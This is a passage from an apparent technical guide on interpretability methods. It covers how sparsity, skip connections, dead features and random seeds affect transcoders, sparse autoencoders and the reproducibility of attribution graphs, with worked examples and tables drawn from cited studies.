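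A researcher using a sparsity penalty can't copy its strength, $\lambda$, from another model and expect the same L0. *DifFRACT* (2026) describes transcoders trained with the same $\lambda$ on two image-generating models, FLUX.1 and Stable Diffusion 3.5. In the part of each model that processes the image, L0 ranged from 137 to 584 for FLUX.1 and from 867 to 2,986 for Stable Diffusion 3.5. Feature activations for Stable Diffusion 3.5 were about a tenth as large, so the same penalty had less effect on them. L0 is therefore more useful to report than $\lambda$.

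A simple baseline keeps only the model's most active neurons and needs no dictionary. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* reports replacement scores on 30 prompts with 10 to 100 active units. The Gemma Scope transcoders, which use JumpReLU, scored higher than the neurons, but TopK transcoders did not. The two sets of transcoders also differed in how they were trained, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the activation function.

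### Sparsity from training and sparsity from pruning

A researcher who wants a small graph can train a sparse transcoder or prune the graph from a denser one. Both can produce the same number of nodes, but training favors features that reduce reconstruction error across all the training text, whereas pruning keeps the nodes that influence one output on one prompt.

In an invented example, three features are active at the last token of a question about a capital city.

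| Feature | Increase in squared error without it | Share of influence on the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Position in the sentence | 16 | 5% |
| Formal writing | 4 | 15% |
| Capital cities | 1 | 80% |

If a TopK transcoder can activate only one feature, the best one to keep is the sentence-position feature. The graph then has one feature node at this token, with 5% of the influence, and an error node with the other 95%. If the transcoder can activate all three features and the researcher prunes the graph to one node, the capital-city feature remains, with 80% of the influence.

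Pruning is also reversible. A researcher who suspects that a node is missing can raise the threshold and look for it, but has to retrain the transcoder to get a feature it never learned.

Relying on pruning alone doesn't work well either. If a very dense transcoder spreads the influence evenly over 1,000 features, keeping 10 of them preserves only 1% of it. The best setting should therefore make the transcoder sparse enough that pruning doesn't have to remove nearly all the active features, but not so sparse that no pruning is needed.

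To find that setting, Lindsey and colleagues took transcoders with different L0s and pruned their graphs by different amounts. Whenever they removed a feature node, they added its output to the error node at the same layer and position and recalculated the replacement score. For a given final graph size, scores were best when the transcoder's training L0 was about five to ten times the number of features per token left after pruning. For a graph with 20 features per token, that means training with an L0 of about 100 to 200.

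Ameisen and colleagues' practice fits this rule. Their 18-layer transcoder had an L0 of 88, and pruning typically removed about 90% of the nodes, which would leave roughly nine features per token.

The factor of five to ten is an estimate based on replacement scores, mainly from GPT-2. It doesn't account for whether features from a denser transcoder are harder to interpret. A researcher working with another model can use it as a starting point and train one sparser and one denser transcoder for comparison.

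### What a skip connection adds

An MLP's output is partly a linear function of its input. An ordinary transcoder has to use features to reproduce this linear part, even if it involves many small changes in many directions. A skip transcoder handles it with a learned matrix:

$$\hat{y} = W_{\mathrm{dec}}\, a + W_{\mathrm{skip}}\, x + b$$

Here $x$ is the MLP's input, $a$ contains the feature activations, and $b$ is a constant. The sparsity penalty doesn't apply to $W_{\mathrm{skip}}$, so the skip path can act on every token without raising L0. With the skip path, the number of active features also no longer limits the rank of the transcoder's Jacobian.

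*Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability* presents skip connections as a clear improvement. At a given increase in the language model's prediction loss, skip transcoders had more interpretable features. The paper doesn't test whether they also produce better attribution graphs.

McDougall and colleagues argue that transcoders should have skip connections. If the skip connection carries information that an MLP merely rotates or rescales, the features can represent mainly what the MLP computes nonlinearly. Skip connections could also give per-layer transcoders some of the benefits of cross-layer ones. When an early feature writes the vector $d$ to the residual stream, a later skip connection adds $W_{\mathrm{skip}}\, d$, as if the feature had another decoder vector in that layer. A cross-layer transcoder learns these later vectors separately for each feature, while a skip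 connection uses one matrix for all features.

#### Better reconstruction, but not better scores

The August 2025 sweep tested how skip connections affect attribution graphs. At the same L0, skip transcoders for GPT-2 had lower reconstruction error than ordinary ones but generally lower replacement scores. They did better only at very high sparsity. On Llama 3.2 1B, skip transcoders had an overall advantage at a given L0, although per-layer transcoders with skip connections still didn't match cross-layer ones. Even on Llama, skip transcoders had lower replacement scores than ordinary transcoders with the same reconstruction error.

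Lindsey and colleagues attribute this to what the two measures count. Everything the skip path gets right lowers reconstruction error, but only the part that comes from earlier features and tokens raises the replacement score. If the skip path passes on an earlier error, that influence still starts at an error node.

For example, suppose earlier features have written 8 in one direction of the residual stream and an earlier error node has written 2 in another. The next MLP adds the two numbers and halves the sum, so it outputs 5. The table compares two transcoders for this MLP.

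| | One feature, no skip path | Skip path |
|---|---|---|
| Output from earlier features | 4.5 | 4 |
| Output from the earlier error | 0 | 1 |
| New error | 0.5 | 0 |
| Share traced to features | 90% | 80% |

The feature reads only the direction that earlier features wrote to, so it misses 0.5 of the output but doesn't pass on the earlier error. The skip path reproduces the output exactly, but a fifth of that output comes from the earlier error. The skip path therefore has the lower reconstruction error, but the feature has the better replacement score.

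The lower score for skip transcoders is partly justified. If nobody knows what an error node represents, copying its contents accurately doesn't explain them. But if the model itself copies the information forward, the skip path describes that step correctly, and the explanation is missing from an earlier layer.

*Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* replaces MLPs with their most active neurons and reports that adding a skip connection improved reconstruction but did not bring the model's predictions closer to the original model's. This suggests that some of what a skip path reconstructs has little effect on the output.

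Skip connections also make graphs harder to read because the skip path has no nodes of its own, so its effects become part of the edges between other nodes. A strong edge from an early feature to a late one may include several linear steps through MLPs that the graph doesn't show. For Gemma 3, McDougall and colleagues released transcoders both with and without skip connections, so researchers can trace the same prompt with each and see whether an intermediate feature disappears.

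### Fine-tuning for the model's predictions

Training a transcoder on reconstruction error weights every part of the MLP's output equally, even if later layers don't use some of it. An alternative is to train the transcoder to preserve the model's predictions. The usual measure of how much the predictions change is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two models assign the same probabilities to every next token and grows as those probabilities move apart.

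Lindsey and colleagues tried this on a per-layer skip transcoder for GPT-2. They replaced all the MLPs at once, without error nodes, and measured the KL divergence from the original model. They then fine-tuned on the sum of this divergence and the reconstruction error, scaled so that both had equal weight.

| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| KL divergence | 0.33 | 0.20 |
| Unexplained variance | 0.226 | 0.23 |
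| Replacement score | 0.723 | 0.705 |

The predictions moved much closer to the original model's, but the replacement score fell slightly, possibly because transcoders at different layers can learn to cancel each other's errors. Suppose the transcoder for layer 3 outputs 1 too little in some direction, and the one for layer 5 learns to output 1 too much. The final residual stream and the predictions are then correct. In the attribution graph, however, both layers have error nodes, and the replacement score uses absolute values, so the two errors add up instead of canceling.

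The drop was small and came from a single experiment. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that more weight on reconstruction might have prevented it. Draye and colleagues found that training directly for a higher replacement score gave unstable and noisy results. For now, it seems better to train on reconstruction error and use the replacement score to choose among the finished transcoders.

### How the wrong L0 produces the wrong features

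A low L0 makes a transcoder leave out useful features. It can also change what the remaining features represent. *Feature Hedging* (Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) provides evidence of this second effect in SAEs trained on artificial data with known concepts.

In one experiment, concept 2 appears only when concept 1 does, and on 20% of those occasions. The SAE has just one feature. Ideally, it would represent concept 1 and ignore concept 2. But if $f_1$ and $f_2$ are perpendicular unit vectors for the two concepts and the feature points along $f_1 + \alpha f_2$, its average squared error whenever concept 1 is present is

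$$\frac{0.8\,\alpha^2 + 0.2\,(1-\alpha)^2}{1+\alpha^2}$$

The error is 0.2 if the feature represents only concept 1 ($\alpha = 0$), but 0.153 if it also includes some of concept 2 ($\alpha \approx 0.24$). Training therefore mixes some of concept 2 into the feature. In the trained SAE, the feature contained about a quarter as much of concept 2 as of concept 1. Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso call this mixing hedging. If two concepts rarely occur together, the feature for one includes a negative amount of the other.

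Unlike absorption, hedging lowers the reconstruction error, not the sparsity penalty, and it is worse in narrower SAEs.

A low L0 can cause the same mixing even when the dictionary has room for every concept. In *Sparse but Wrong*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025) generated data from 50 concepts, with an average of 11 present at a time. An SAE with an L0 of 11 recovered all 50. With an L0 of 5, every feature was a mixture, yet the mean squared error was 2.73, lower than the 4.88 for the correct features when limited to the same L0. Someone comparing the two dictionaries by reconstruction error at that L0 would therefore have rejected the correct one.

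An L0 of 18 also produced mixed features, but many others remained correct. The SAE still learned the right features when L0 started at 20 and gradually fell to 11, whereas many features stayed wrong when it started at 2 and rose to 11. This supports starting with a high L0, as Zhuo and colleagues did when they lowered their transcoders' limit from 3,600 active features per token to 360 over the first quarter of training.

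#### Looking for the right L0

In a real language model, nobody knows how many concepts are present at each token. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso propose an indirect test. Features that mix the same concepts point in more similar directions, so the average similarity between decoder vectors should be lowest near the right L0. For $h$ features with decoder vectors $d_i$, the measure is

$$c_{\mathrm{dec}} = \frac{2}{h(h-1)} \sum_{i<j} \left| \cos(d_i, d_j) \right|$$

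In the artificial data, $c_{\mathrm{dec}}$ was lowest at the correct L0. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso then trained SAEs with 32,768 features on one layer each of Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B. In both models, $c_{\mathrm{dec}}$ rose sharply when L0 fell below about 200. SAEs with an L0 near 200 were also best at a separate test, which uses a few features to detect a given concept. Many public SAEs have an L0 under 100, so they conclude that most are too sparse.

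The measure is better at ruling out a bad L0 than at finding the best one. For Gemma, it stayed almost flat over a wide range of L0 values above 200. *SynthSAEBench* (2026) could help check such measures, since it provides a larger artificial test with 16,384 known concepts, of which 34 are present on average.

Earlier evidence suggests that L0 matters less than width. To measure hedging in Gemma 2 2B, Chanin and colleagues added 64 features to a trained SAE, continued training, and checked how far the old decoder vectors moved along the new ones. Very low L0s increased hedging in BatchTopK SAEs, but narrow widths increased it much more. However, this test detects old features that contained parts of missing ones. It may not detect a low L0 making the SAE mix concepts that already have their own features.

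An L0 of 200 isn't a suitable target for transcoders, because they have to reproduce only what each MLP adds, not everything earlier layers may have written. Nobody seems to have repeated the experiments with transcoders, but the pressure to mix concepts should still exist, because transcoders also minimize squared error with a limited number of active features.

In an attribution graph, mixed features would create false edges. Suppose a "dog" feature has an activation of 5 and a decoder vector that contains −0.2 times the direction for "cat". A later feature that reads the "cat" direction then receives an edge of −1 from "dog". If the model wrote nothing in that direction, another feature or an error node must contribute +1 to cancel the edge. The total is correct, but the graph wrongly shows the "dog" feature suppressing the later feature.

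### Dead features

A dead feature never, or almost never, activates. It counts toward the dictionary's size but doesn't appear in any graph, so the effective width is smaller than the stated one. If 70% of the features in a dictionary of 32,000 are dead, at most 9,600 can become nodes.

The sparsity setting affects coverage partly through dead features. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a strong penalty early in training can silence features before they learn anything useful. TopK can also silence features, because one that never ranks among the top $k$ doesn't contribute to the reconstruction and gets no training signal from it. In SAEs for a weather model, *Towards mechanistic understanding in a data-driven weather model* (2025) found that dead features took much longer to revive with a lower $k$, and some of the sparsest runs never revived all of them.

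The model being studied also matters. *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports that the same SAE setup produced almost no dead features on GPT-2 but 72% on AlphaFold3, which predicts protein structures. The paper traces the difference to dimensions with unusually large activations. For example, if every activation vector has a value of 10 in one dimension, a feature whose encoder weight for that dimension starts at −0.3 begins training with −3 added to its preactivation on every input. The other dimensions may never contribute enough to make the preactivation positive.

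A common remedy for dead features is an auxiliary loss that trains them to reconstruct the error left by the active features. Shi and colleagues cite SAEs in which this kind of measure reduced the share of dead features from as much as 90% to 7%. *Aligned Training* (2026) constrains how SAEs train to prevent dead features, which reduced their share from about 20% to almost zero without an auxiliary loss.

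In Zhuo and colleagues' transcoders, 3% of the features were dead with TopK and 41% with JumpReLU, which left nearly 32,000 working features per layer with TopK and about 19,000 with JumpReLU. They also found that unexplained variance was proportional to width to the power −0.16. If the only effect of dead features is to reduce the width, they would raise the unexplained variance from 27% to about 29%. That increase is less than half of the gap in unexplained variance between the two transcoders.

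A low share of dead features doesn't prove that training went well. Lindsey and colleagues warn that a loss meant to keep features alive can do so without making them useful. They recommend tracking how often each feature is active during training, as well as when it was last active, because a falling rate gives an earlier warning.

The number of dead features also depends on how "dead" is defined. *Understanding AI from the Inside* gives the example of an activation rate below 0.01%, but a useful feature for a rare kind of request might be active on only 0.001% of tokens. Removing or resetting such a feature could leave an error node where a researcher needs an explanation.

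### Recognizing a poor setting

The most direct test is to trace ordinary held-out passages with transcoders that have the same width but different L0s. Researchers studying Gemma 3 can do this without training their own transcoders, because the Gemma Scope 2 collection includes transcoders with several L0s. The table lists signs that the setting is too sparse or too dense.

| What to examine | Too sparse | Too dense |
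|---|---|---|
| Replacement score | Rises clearly with a higher L0 | Hardly changes with a higher L0 |
| Unpruned graph | Important paths end at error nodes | Many nodes each have a tiny influence |
| Features | Many are dead or mix related concepts | Many are active on a large share of tokens |
| Similarity of decoder vectors | Rises sharply as L0 falls | May rise again as L0 increases |

No single sign is conclusive. Paths can also end at error nodes because the prompt is unlike the training text, and a feature active on many tokens may represent something general, such as the language of the text. A setting is more likely to be wrong if the signs appear on ordinary passages and weaken when L0 changes.

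A single L0 may also be too low for some features and too high for others. In an SAE with an L0 of 750, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found signs that some features had become cleaner while others had become more mixed. They suspect that JumpReLU handles this better than BatchTopK because it learns a separate threshold for each feature. So even if a dictionary's average scores are good, a researcher should look at what activates the features on a path in a graph, including what activates them weakly, before relying on that path.

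## Repeating the training with another random seed

Two transcoders with the same architecture, training text, width and sparsity can have different features if training started from different random weights. The loss has many local minima, and the starting weights affect which one a run reaches. The seed doesn't affect the language model, so anything in an attribution graph that changes with the seed comes from the transcoder.

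No one seems to have published a comparison of attribution graphs from transcoders that differ only in their seed. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* compares the features of such transcoders, but nearly all the other evidence about the effect of the seed comes from SAEs.

### How many features two SAEs share

In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained SAEs on the output of one MLP in Pythia-160M, a small language model. Each SAE had 32,768 features and was trained on the same 8 billion tokens in the same order, so only the starting weights differed. Like Ghosh and colleagues, Paulo and Belrose counted a feature as shared only if both its encoder and decoder vectors matched.

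By this definition, the two SAEs shared only 42% of their features. For SAEs with 131,072 features trained on Llama 3 8B, the share was 30%. The conference version, Paulo and Belrose (2026), has the same title and percentages. An earlier post by EleutherAI, their research group, gives 53% for what seems to be the same experiment on Pythia, so the exact share is less certain than the general result. None of these experiments included transcoders, although the SAEs reconstructed MLP outputs, which transcoders predict.

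Across nine SAEs trained with different seeds, about 35% of an SAE's features had no match in any of the other eight. If every feature had an independent 42% chance of a match in each of the other SAEs, only $0.58^8$, or about 1%, would have no match. Some features must therefore appear in most runs and others in almost none.

A feature can have a clear label and still not reappear when the training is repeated with another seed. In one SAE, a feature responded to abbreviated place names and institutions in legal citations, and a language model given that description could tell with 85% accuracy which passages activated it. The most similar feature in the other SAE responded to punctuation marks. On average, though, features that appeared in more of the nine SAEs had better descriptions.

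The share of matching features fell as SAEs got wider or had more active features, and rose with longer training. *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (2025) reports an average match rate of 93.3% across five seeds for an SAE with just 15 features. The effect of width complicates circuit tracing, because a researcher who needs a wide dictionary to cover a rare subject also gets one that depends more on the seed.

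### The evidence from transcoders

The transcoder experiment in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* used pairs of TopK transcoders for layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B, with 64 active features per token. The two transcoders in each pair differed only in their starting weights. A feature counted as shared if its encoder and decoder vectors both had a cosine similarity above 0.7 with those of a feature in the other transcoder.

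| Width | Shared features | Share of dictionary | Share of activations | Neuron features among the shared ones |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32,000 | 9,800 | 30% | 30% | 78% |
| 65,000 | 13,000 | 20% | 25% | 74% |
| 128,000 | 16,500 | 13% | 22% | 67% |
| 256,000 | 20,400 | 8% | 20% | 62% |
| 1 million | 22,000 | 2% | 14% | 48% |

Making the dictionary 32 times as wide little more than doubled the number of shared features. The activations column matters most for attribution graphs, because only active features become nodes. Even in the narrowest transcoders, 70% of activations came from features without a close match in the other run.

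Neuron features, which copy a single MLP neuron, were far more reproducible than the rest. Around 90% of them had a match at every width, compared with about 9% of other features in the narrowest transcoders and 1% in the widest.

Part of this gap comes from features that had barely moved from their random starting directions. In TopK transcoders with 262,000 features, the encoder vectors of non-neuron features had a median cosine similarity of 0.48 to their starting vectors, and the values were spread almost evenly over the whole range. Suppose a feature keeps a similarity of $c$ to its starting vector, and two runs learn exactly the same thing apart from that leftover. Random vectors in a space with 2,560 dimensions are nearly perpendicular, so the cosine similarity between the two encoder vectors is about

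$$1 - c^2$$

If $c$ is 0.48, the similarity is 0.77 and the features count as a match. If $c$ is above about 0.55, the similarity drops below 0.7 and they don't count as a match, even though they learned the same thing. Many features had a higher $c$ than that, so some of the mismatch comes from unfinished training. These runs used about 490 million tokens, compared with 8 billion for the Pythia SAEs.

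The activation function also matters. In a JumpReLU transcoder with the same scale of starting weights, most working features ended up far from their initial directions. JumpReLU transcoders also had a substantial number of shared features that were not neuron features. The percentages in the table are therefore probably too pessimistic for the JumpReLU transcoders used for many published attribution graphs.

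The slow growth in shared features loosely fits the theory of atomic features. The theorem of Peng and colleagues covers any SAE whose loss is close enough to the lowest possible, whatever its seed, but it guarantees recovery only for the most common concepts. If the frequency of the $i$-th most common concept is proportional to $i^{-1.5}$, the number of concepts guaranteed to be recovered grows with the cube root of the dictionary's width, so making the dictionary 32 times as wide only about triples that number. In their simulations, SAEs recovered many more concepts than the theorem guarantees.

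Changing the training data didn't remove all the overlap either. When Peng and colleagues trained SAEs with 16,384 features on different collections of text, 26% to 59% of the decoder vectors matched between any two. With principal component analysis, an older method that finds the directions of greatest variance, at most 15% matched. Common concepts would explain why some features survive changes in both data and seed. However, these SAEs were trained on text embeddings, not MLP outputs.

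### Features that nearly always or almost never return

Two runs are enough to measure how many features match, but measuring how reliably each feature reappears takes more. Gerasimov and colleagues therefore trained 96 TopK SAEs on the residual stream at layer 7 of GPT-2, each with 16,384 features and 64 active at a time. They looked for each feature of one SAE in the other 95. On average, a feature reappeared in about 75% of them. About 52% of features were stable, meaning they reappeared in at least 95% of the other runs, and about 10% were unstable, reappearing in at most 5%.

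The 0.75 rate doesn't contradict the 42% on Pythia. Gerasimov and colleagues compared only decoder vectors, whereas Paulo and Belrose also required the encoder vectors to match. The GPT-2 SAEs were also half as wide and reconstructed the residual stream rather than an MLP's output. The stricter test is more relevant to attribution graphs because a feature's encoder vector determines the edges into it.

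In the GPT-2 SAEs, Gerasimov and colleagues found that switching off stable features did much more damage than switching off four times as many unstable ones, both to the reconstruction and to GPT-2's predictions when the reconstruction replaced the real activations. They switched off more unstable features because each was active less often, on 0.18% of tokens on average compared with 0.44% for stable ones. On these averages, switching off the unstable features removes about 1.6 times as many activations as switching off the stable ones.

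The automated descriptions of stable and unstable features also differ. The word "substring" appeared in 39% of the descriptions of unstable features and 11% of those of stable ones, while "phrase" appeared in 4% for unstable features and 32% for stable ones. GPT-5 classified features as stable or unstable from their descriptions alone with 88% accuracy. A graph about spelling or acronyms may therefore be more sensitive to the seed than one about the subject of a sentence.

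As training grew from 10 million to 10 billion tokens, the share of unstable features fell and then leveled off at about 8%.

#### Why some directions can't settle

Gerasimov and colleagues generated artificial activations from 100 known features in 32 dimensions to check that different choices of axes for the same subspace could cause the instability. Eighty of the features pointed in general directions, and the other 20 lay in a single plane.

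SAEs recovered the 80 general features with nearly every seed, but recovered the 20 features in the plane only about 25% of the time. Two coordinates are enough to describe any point in a plane, so many different sets of features can describe combinations of the 20 equally well, and the loss is little or no lower for the original set.

If unstable nodes in a real graph have the same cause, a researcher can't make them reliable by finding better labels. The plane, rather than the individual features, would be reproducible across seeds, so researchers could compare the total effect of all the features that write to it. The artificial data shows that this mechanism is possible, but not that it accounts for every unstable feature in GPT-2.

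### Ten nodes in one graph

A circuit usually involves several features, so small chances of failure add up. Suppose a pruned graph has ten feature nodes and each has a 0.75 chance of reappearing with a new seed. If the outcomes are independent, the chance that all ten reappear is

$$0.75^{10} \approx 0.056$$

On average, 7.5 of the ten nodes would return, but all ten would return in only about one run out of 18. If each node had a 0.30 chance of returning, which is the average for active features in the narrowest TopK transcoders, three would return on average, and all ten would return in fewer than one run out of 100,000.

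The average can be misleading, though, because reappearance rates differ so much between features. The table shows the chance that all ten nodes reappear in each of several graphs, assuming that each node reappears independently of the others.

| Reappearance rates of the ten nodes | Chance that all return |
|---|---|
| All 0.75 | 0.056 |
| All 0.95 | 0.60 |
| All 0.99 | 0.90 |
| Nine at 0.99, one at 0.05 | 0.05 |

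This test requires all ten nodes to be stable, which is the strictest standard of agreement, so one unstable node makes an otherwise reliable graph fail. But a researcher may lose nothing important if that node has little influence, and a supernode could reappear after retraining even if one of its members didn't.

A real graph may do better than 0.056 because its nodes aren't a random sample of the dictionary. In the GPT-2 SAEs, stable features outnumbered unstable ones by about 5 to 1. Weighting each group by how often its features are active raises the ratio to about 13 to 1, so the features active on a given prompt should be more reproducible than average. Pruning keeps the nodes with the most influence on the output, which may help further if those nodes tend to be stable. Graph nodes in late layers may also be more reproducible because a large share of them are neuron features, which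 nearly always had a match.

The outcomes may not be independent, either. If two nodes lie in the same unstable plane, a new choice of axes is likely to replace both. If all ten nodes always returned or disappeared together, the chance of keeping the whole set would be 0.75.

However, the masking experiment measured effects averaged over ordinary text. A feature for a rare chemical might contribute almost nothing to that average and still decide the answer to one question, and rare features are less likely to return. To find out whether influential nodes are stable, researchers could train several transcoders that differ only in their seed, trace the same prompts with one of them, and look for each node in the others. If $b_i$ is the influence of node $i$ on the output and $p_i$ its reappearance rate, the relevant average is

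$$\bar{p} = \frac{\sum_i b_i\, p_i}{\sum_i b_i}$$

If $\bar{p}$ is clearly higher than the plain average over all active features, the most influential parts of the graph are more reproducible than the dictionary as a whole. Comparing nodes with similar activation frequencies would show whether influence itself predicts stability or whether influential features are more stable only because they activate more often.

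### How much of a whole graph survives

To compare whole graphs, Li trained pairs of TopK SAEs on layers 3 and 4 of Pythia-70M with six seeds. Each SAE had 16,384 features, 32 of them active at a time. Only 20% of decoder vectors had a close enough match in a single vector from the other seed. This helps explain why translating graphs scored 0.57 with combinations of features but only 0.22 with one-to-one matching.

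Those scores include connections between inactive features, which an attribution graph leaves out. When Li tried to reproduce only the connections between features active in run A, using all the features of run B, the score rose to 0.85. When Li also limited run B to its active features, as a normal attribution graph would, the score fell to 0.47. Much of the information about a circuit may therefore be present in run B's dictionary but missing from its graph.

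The order of the training data has a similar effect. Li also trained two pairs of SAEs from the same starting weights but with the data in a different order. For these pairs, limiting the graph to active features reduced the score by 0.34, compared with 0.38 for pairs trained with different seeds. Fixing the seed for the weights therefore doesn't make a graph reproducible if the data order changes.

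#### Why features near the cutoff matter

With TopK, a tiny difference in preactivation can decide whether a feature becomes a node. If two runs learn the same three features but with slightly different preactivations on one prompt, and TopK keeps only two of the three features in each run, the two graphs may have different nodes.

| Feature | Preactivation in run A | Preactivation in run B |
|---|---|---|
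| Sport | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| Athlete | 2.1 | 2.0 |
| Team | 2.0 | 2.1 |

Run A's graph has a node for "athlete" and run B's has one for "team", each with an activation of 2.1. The preactivations differ by only 0.1, but one node has replaced the other. With ReLU, which keeps every positive value, both graphs would include all three features with nearly the same activations.

Li tested whether such features explain the loss by adding inactive features back to B's graph, starting with those closest to the cutoff. The nearest tenth recovered 73% of the drop from 0.85 to 0.47, compared with 11% for a tenth chosen at random. This is good evidence that closeness to the cutoff matters. But a tenth of the inactive features is about 1,600, 50 times the number of active features, and adding that many would make a graph unreadable. A researcher comparing two graphs could instead check the preactivations of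 specific features that seem to be missing from one of them.

The same effect appears when a researcher intervenes on a feature. In five publicly available pairs of TopK SAEs, setting one feature to zero changed which features were active in the next layer in 74% to 89% of cases. In those cases, the features that switched on or off accounted for an average of 73% to 84% of the squared change in activations. In a pair of ReLU SAEs, at least one feature switched on or off in 69% of cases, but those features accounted for only 5% of the change, because a ReLU feature switches on gradually.

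An attribution graph assumes that the set of active features stays the same. When a feature was zeroed in one pair of TopK SAEs for Pythia-70M, the graph's predictions of the next layer's activations had a median error of 74% of the true change. Applying the TopK rule again to the predicted preactivations, which Li calls a margin graph, reduced the error to 12%. For the ReLU pair, the ordinary prediction was already within 7.5%.

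But more accurate activations didn't lead to better predictions of the model's behavior. Li inserted both sets of predicted activations into Pythia-70M and measured the model's preference for the verb form that agrees with the subject. The margin graph's average error was 0.285, compared with 0.146 for the ordinary graph and 0.237 for predicting no change. When one feature replaces another, the SAE's output can change much more than the model's own activation, and a change in the reconstruction error cancels the difference. The test kept the old reconstruction error, so the difference remained.

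This suggests that some differences between seeds are harmless changes in description. "Athlete" and "team" could trade places near the cutoff with little effect on what the model does. But Li tested only one task on one pair of SAEs, so a node that disappears with a new seed still needs checking. JumpReLU transcoders could have the same problem, since a feature with a threshold of 2 jumps from 0 to 2 when it switches on. Li's measurements cover only TopK and ReLU SAEs.

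### Choosing a more reproducible activation function

ReLU SAEs also learn more reproducible features. Gerasimov and colleagues compared several types of SAE with the same width on the same GPT-2 layer. HierarchicalTopK trains one SAE to work with several limits on the number of active features.

| SAE type | Active features | Variance explained | Stable | Unstable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with L1 penalty | 62 | 83.3% | 81.0% | 0.3% |
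| HierarchicalTopK | 64 | 87.6% | 71.6% | 2.8% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 88.4% | 62.0% | 3.4% |
| TopK | 32 | 86.2% | 61.9% | 5.3% |
| TopK | 64 | 89.2% | 52.2% | 9.8% |

The ReLU SAE has almost no unstable features, but it leaves about one and a half times as much variance unexplained as TopK with a similar number of active features. That would probably mean larger error nodes in an attribution graph. JumpReLU looks like a better compromise, since it reconstructs almost as well as TopK and has about a third as many unstable features. Paulo and Belrose also found more overlap between ReLU SAEs, and suggest that TopK's sudden switching makes it harder for different runs to reach the same solution.

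### Training for features that return

Researchers who have already trained several SAEs can combine the most reproducible features into a new one. Gerasimov and colleagues pooled the decoder vectors from several runs, removed near-duplicates and estimated how often each remaining vector reappeared. They initialized a new SAE of the usual size with the vectors that reappeared most often and trained it briefly. The new SAE explained nearly as much variance as an ordinary one and did about as well on a set of standard tests. Starting from the least reproducible vectors gave much worse reconstruction.

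During the extra training, some of the reproducible features moved toward directions that reappeared less often across seeds. Directions that vary between seeds can therefore still be useful for reconstruction, and a pool without them may be incomplete.

Most of the compute for pooling goes to repeated training. A modest number of runs was enough for the GPT-2 SAEs, but Ameisen and colleagues estimated that training a 2-million-feature cross-layer transcoder for Gemma 2 2B takes 210 GPU hours, so even five runs would take 1,050. Finding the matches also takes a lot of time and memory. According to EleutherAI, the Hungarian algorithm took eight hours and more than 300 GB of memory for SAEs with 131,000 features, although many-to-one matching takes less compute.

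Pooling transcoders would also require keeping each feature's encoder vector with its decoder vectors. A transcoder's input and target are different vectors, so it is hard to infer from the decoder alone what should activate the feature. In an SAE, the decoder vector is a reasonable first guess for the encoder vector because the input and target are the same activation.

#### Penalizing large weights

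An approach that takes less compute is to add a penalty on the size of the weights to the training loss. In *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization*, Jedryszek and Crook (2026) tried an L2 penalty, which is proportional to the sum of the squared weights, on TopK SAEs for a version of Pythia-70M. Across three seeds, the share of working features that met Paulo and Belrose's strict matching criteria rose from under 2% to about 35%.

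Most of that increase comes from having fewer features. With 40 active features per token, the ordinary SAE had 16,384 working features and the regularized one had only 1,699. Two percent of 16,384 is about 330, and 35% of 1,699 is about 600, so the number of shared features probably rose by much less than the percentage did. Jedryszek and Crook suspect that an ordinary SAE with about 1,500 features would learn similar ones, but they didn't train one for comparison.

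Adding a surviving feature's decoder vector while the model was writing changed the text as expected in 13.0% of attempts, compared with 6.3% for the ordinary SAE. But that comparison excludes features without a valid automated description, which were 115 of the 300 sampled from the regularized SAE and none of those from the ordinary one. Losing 90% of the dictionary could also hurt circuit tracing by removing a rare feature that a particular prompt depends on.

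The method would need new tests on transcoders. In these SAEs, each encoder vector started out equal to its decoder vector. Jedryszek and Crook identified working features partly by whether the two still pointed in similar directions. But a good transcoder feature can read one direction and write a completely different one.

#### Ensembles, archetypes and ordered features

Other SAE methods change what training can learn or combine several runs. Gerasimov and colleagues describe ensembles that join the features of several SAEs into one large dictionary. This keeps features that a single run would miss, but it also repeats the stable ones. If five SAEs each contain the same feature and the ensemble averages their outputs, the graph has five similar nodes, each with a fifth of the original edge weight. Pruning could remove all five unless the researcher groups them first.

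Archetypal SAEs tie their decoder vectors to representative examples from the data. This limits how arbitrary the directions learned in a run can be, although a concept that never appears by itself might have no suitable example. The choice of data also matters more.

Ordered dictionaries, such as Matryoshka SAEs, require each of a series of increasingly large sets of features to reconstruct the activation, which can determine which axes are chosen in a plane. If activations vary more along (0.6, 0.8) than in any other direction, the first feature should point that way in every run. But if they vary equally in all directions, the ordering does not favor any axis.

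Another method repeatedly trains an SAE and keeps only the features that contribute most to the model's predictions. Jedryszek and Crook report that it ended with a core of 197 features out of about 65,000. A core that small may be highly reproducible but is unlikely to cover most of what a researcher wants to trace. Nobody seems to have published a test of any of these approaches on attribution graphs.

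### When two seeds agree for the wrong reason

Agreement between seeds does carry information about the language model. When Gerasimov and colleagues repeated their experiment on a GPT-2 with random weights, most of the stable features disappeared. Automated descriptions of the features could still score well, so it was possible to tell that the dictionary was meaningless from its low reproducibility but not from those scores.

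But the agreement is weaker evidence if the runs were not independent. Paulo and Belrose learned from Google DeepMind that every SAE in the original Gemma Scope collection started from the same random seed. They think this probably contributed to the close matches that other researchers had found between SAEs for neighboring layers. Similarly, if two transcoders start from the same MLP neurons or the same pool of features, their features might match because training never moved them far from where they started.

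Independent runs can also learn the same wrong feature if the loss favors it. The mixed feature in the hedging example gives the lowest error whatever the seed, so all runs should learn it. Reducing the number of active features made the GPT-2 SAEs more reproducible, but it can also force separate concepts into the same feature. A transcoder with a very low L0 might produce nearly the same graph with every seed and still assign the model's computation to the wrong features.

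## Testing a traced circuit and reporting how far it holds

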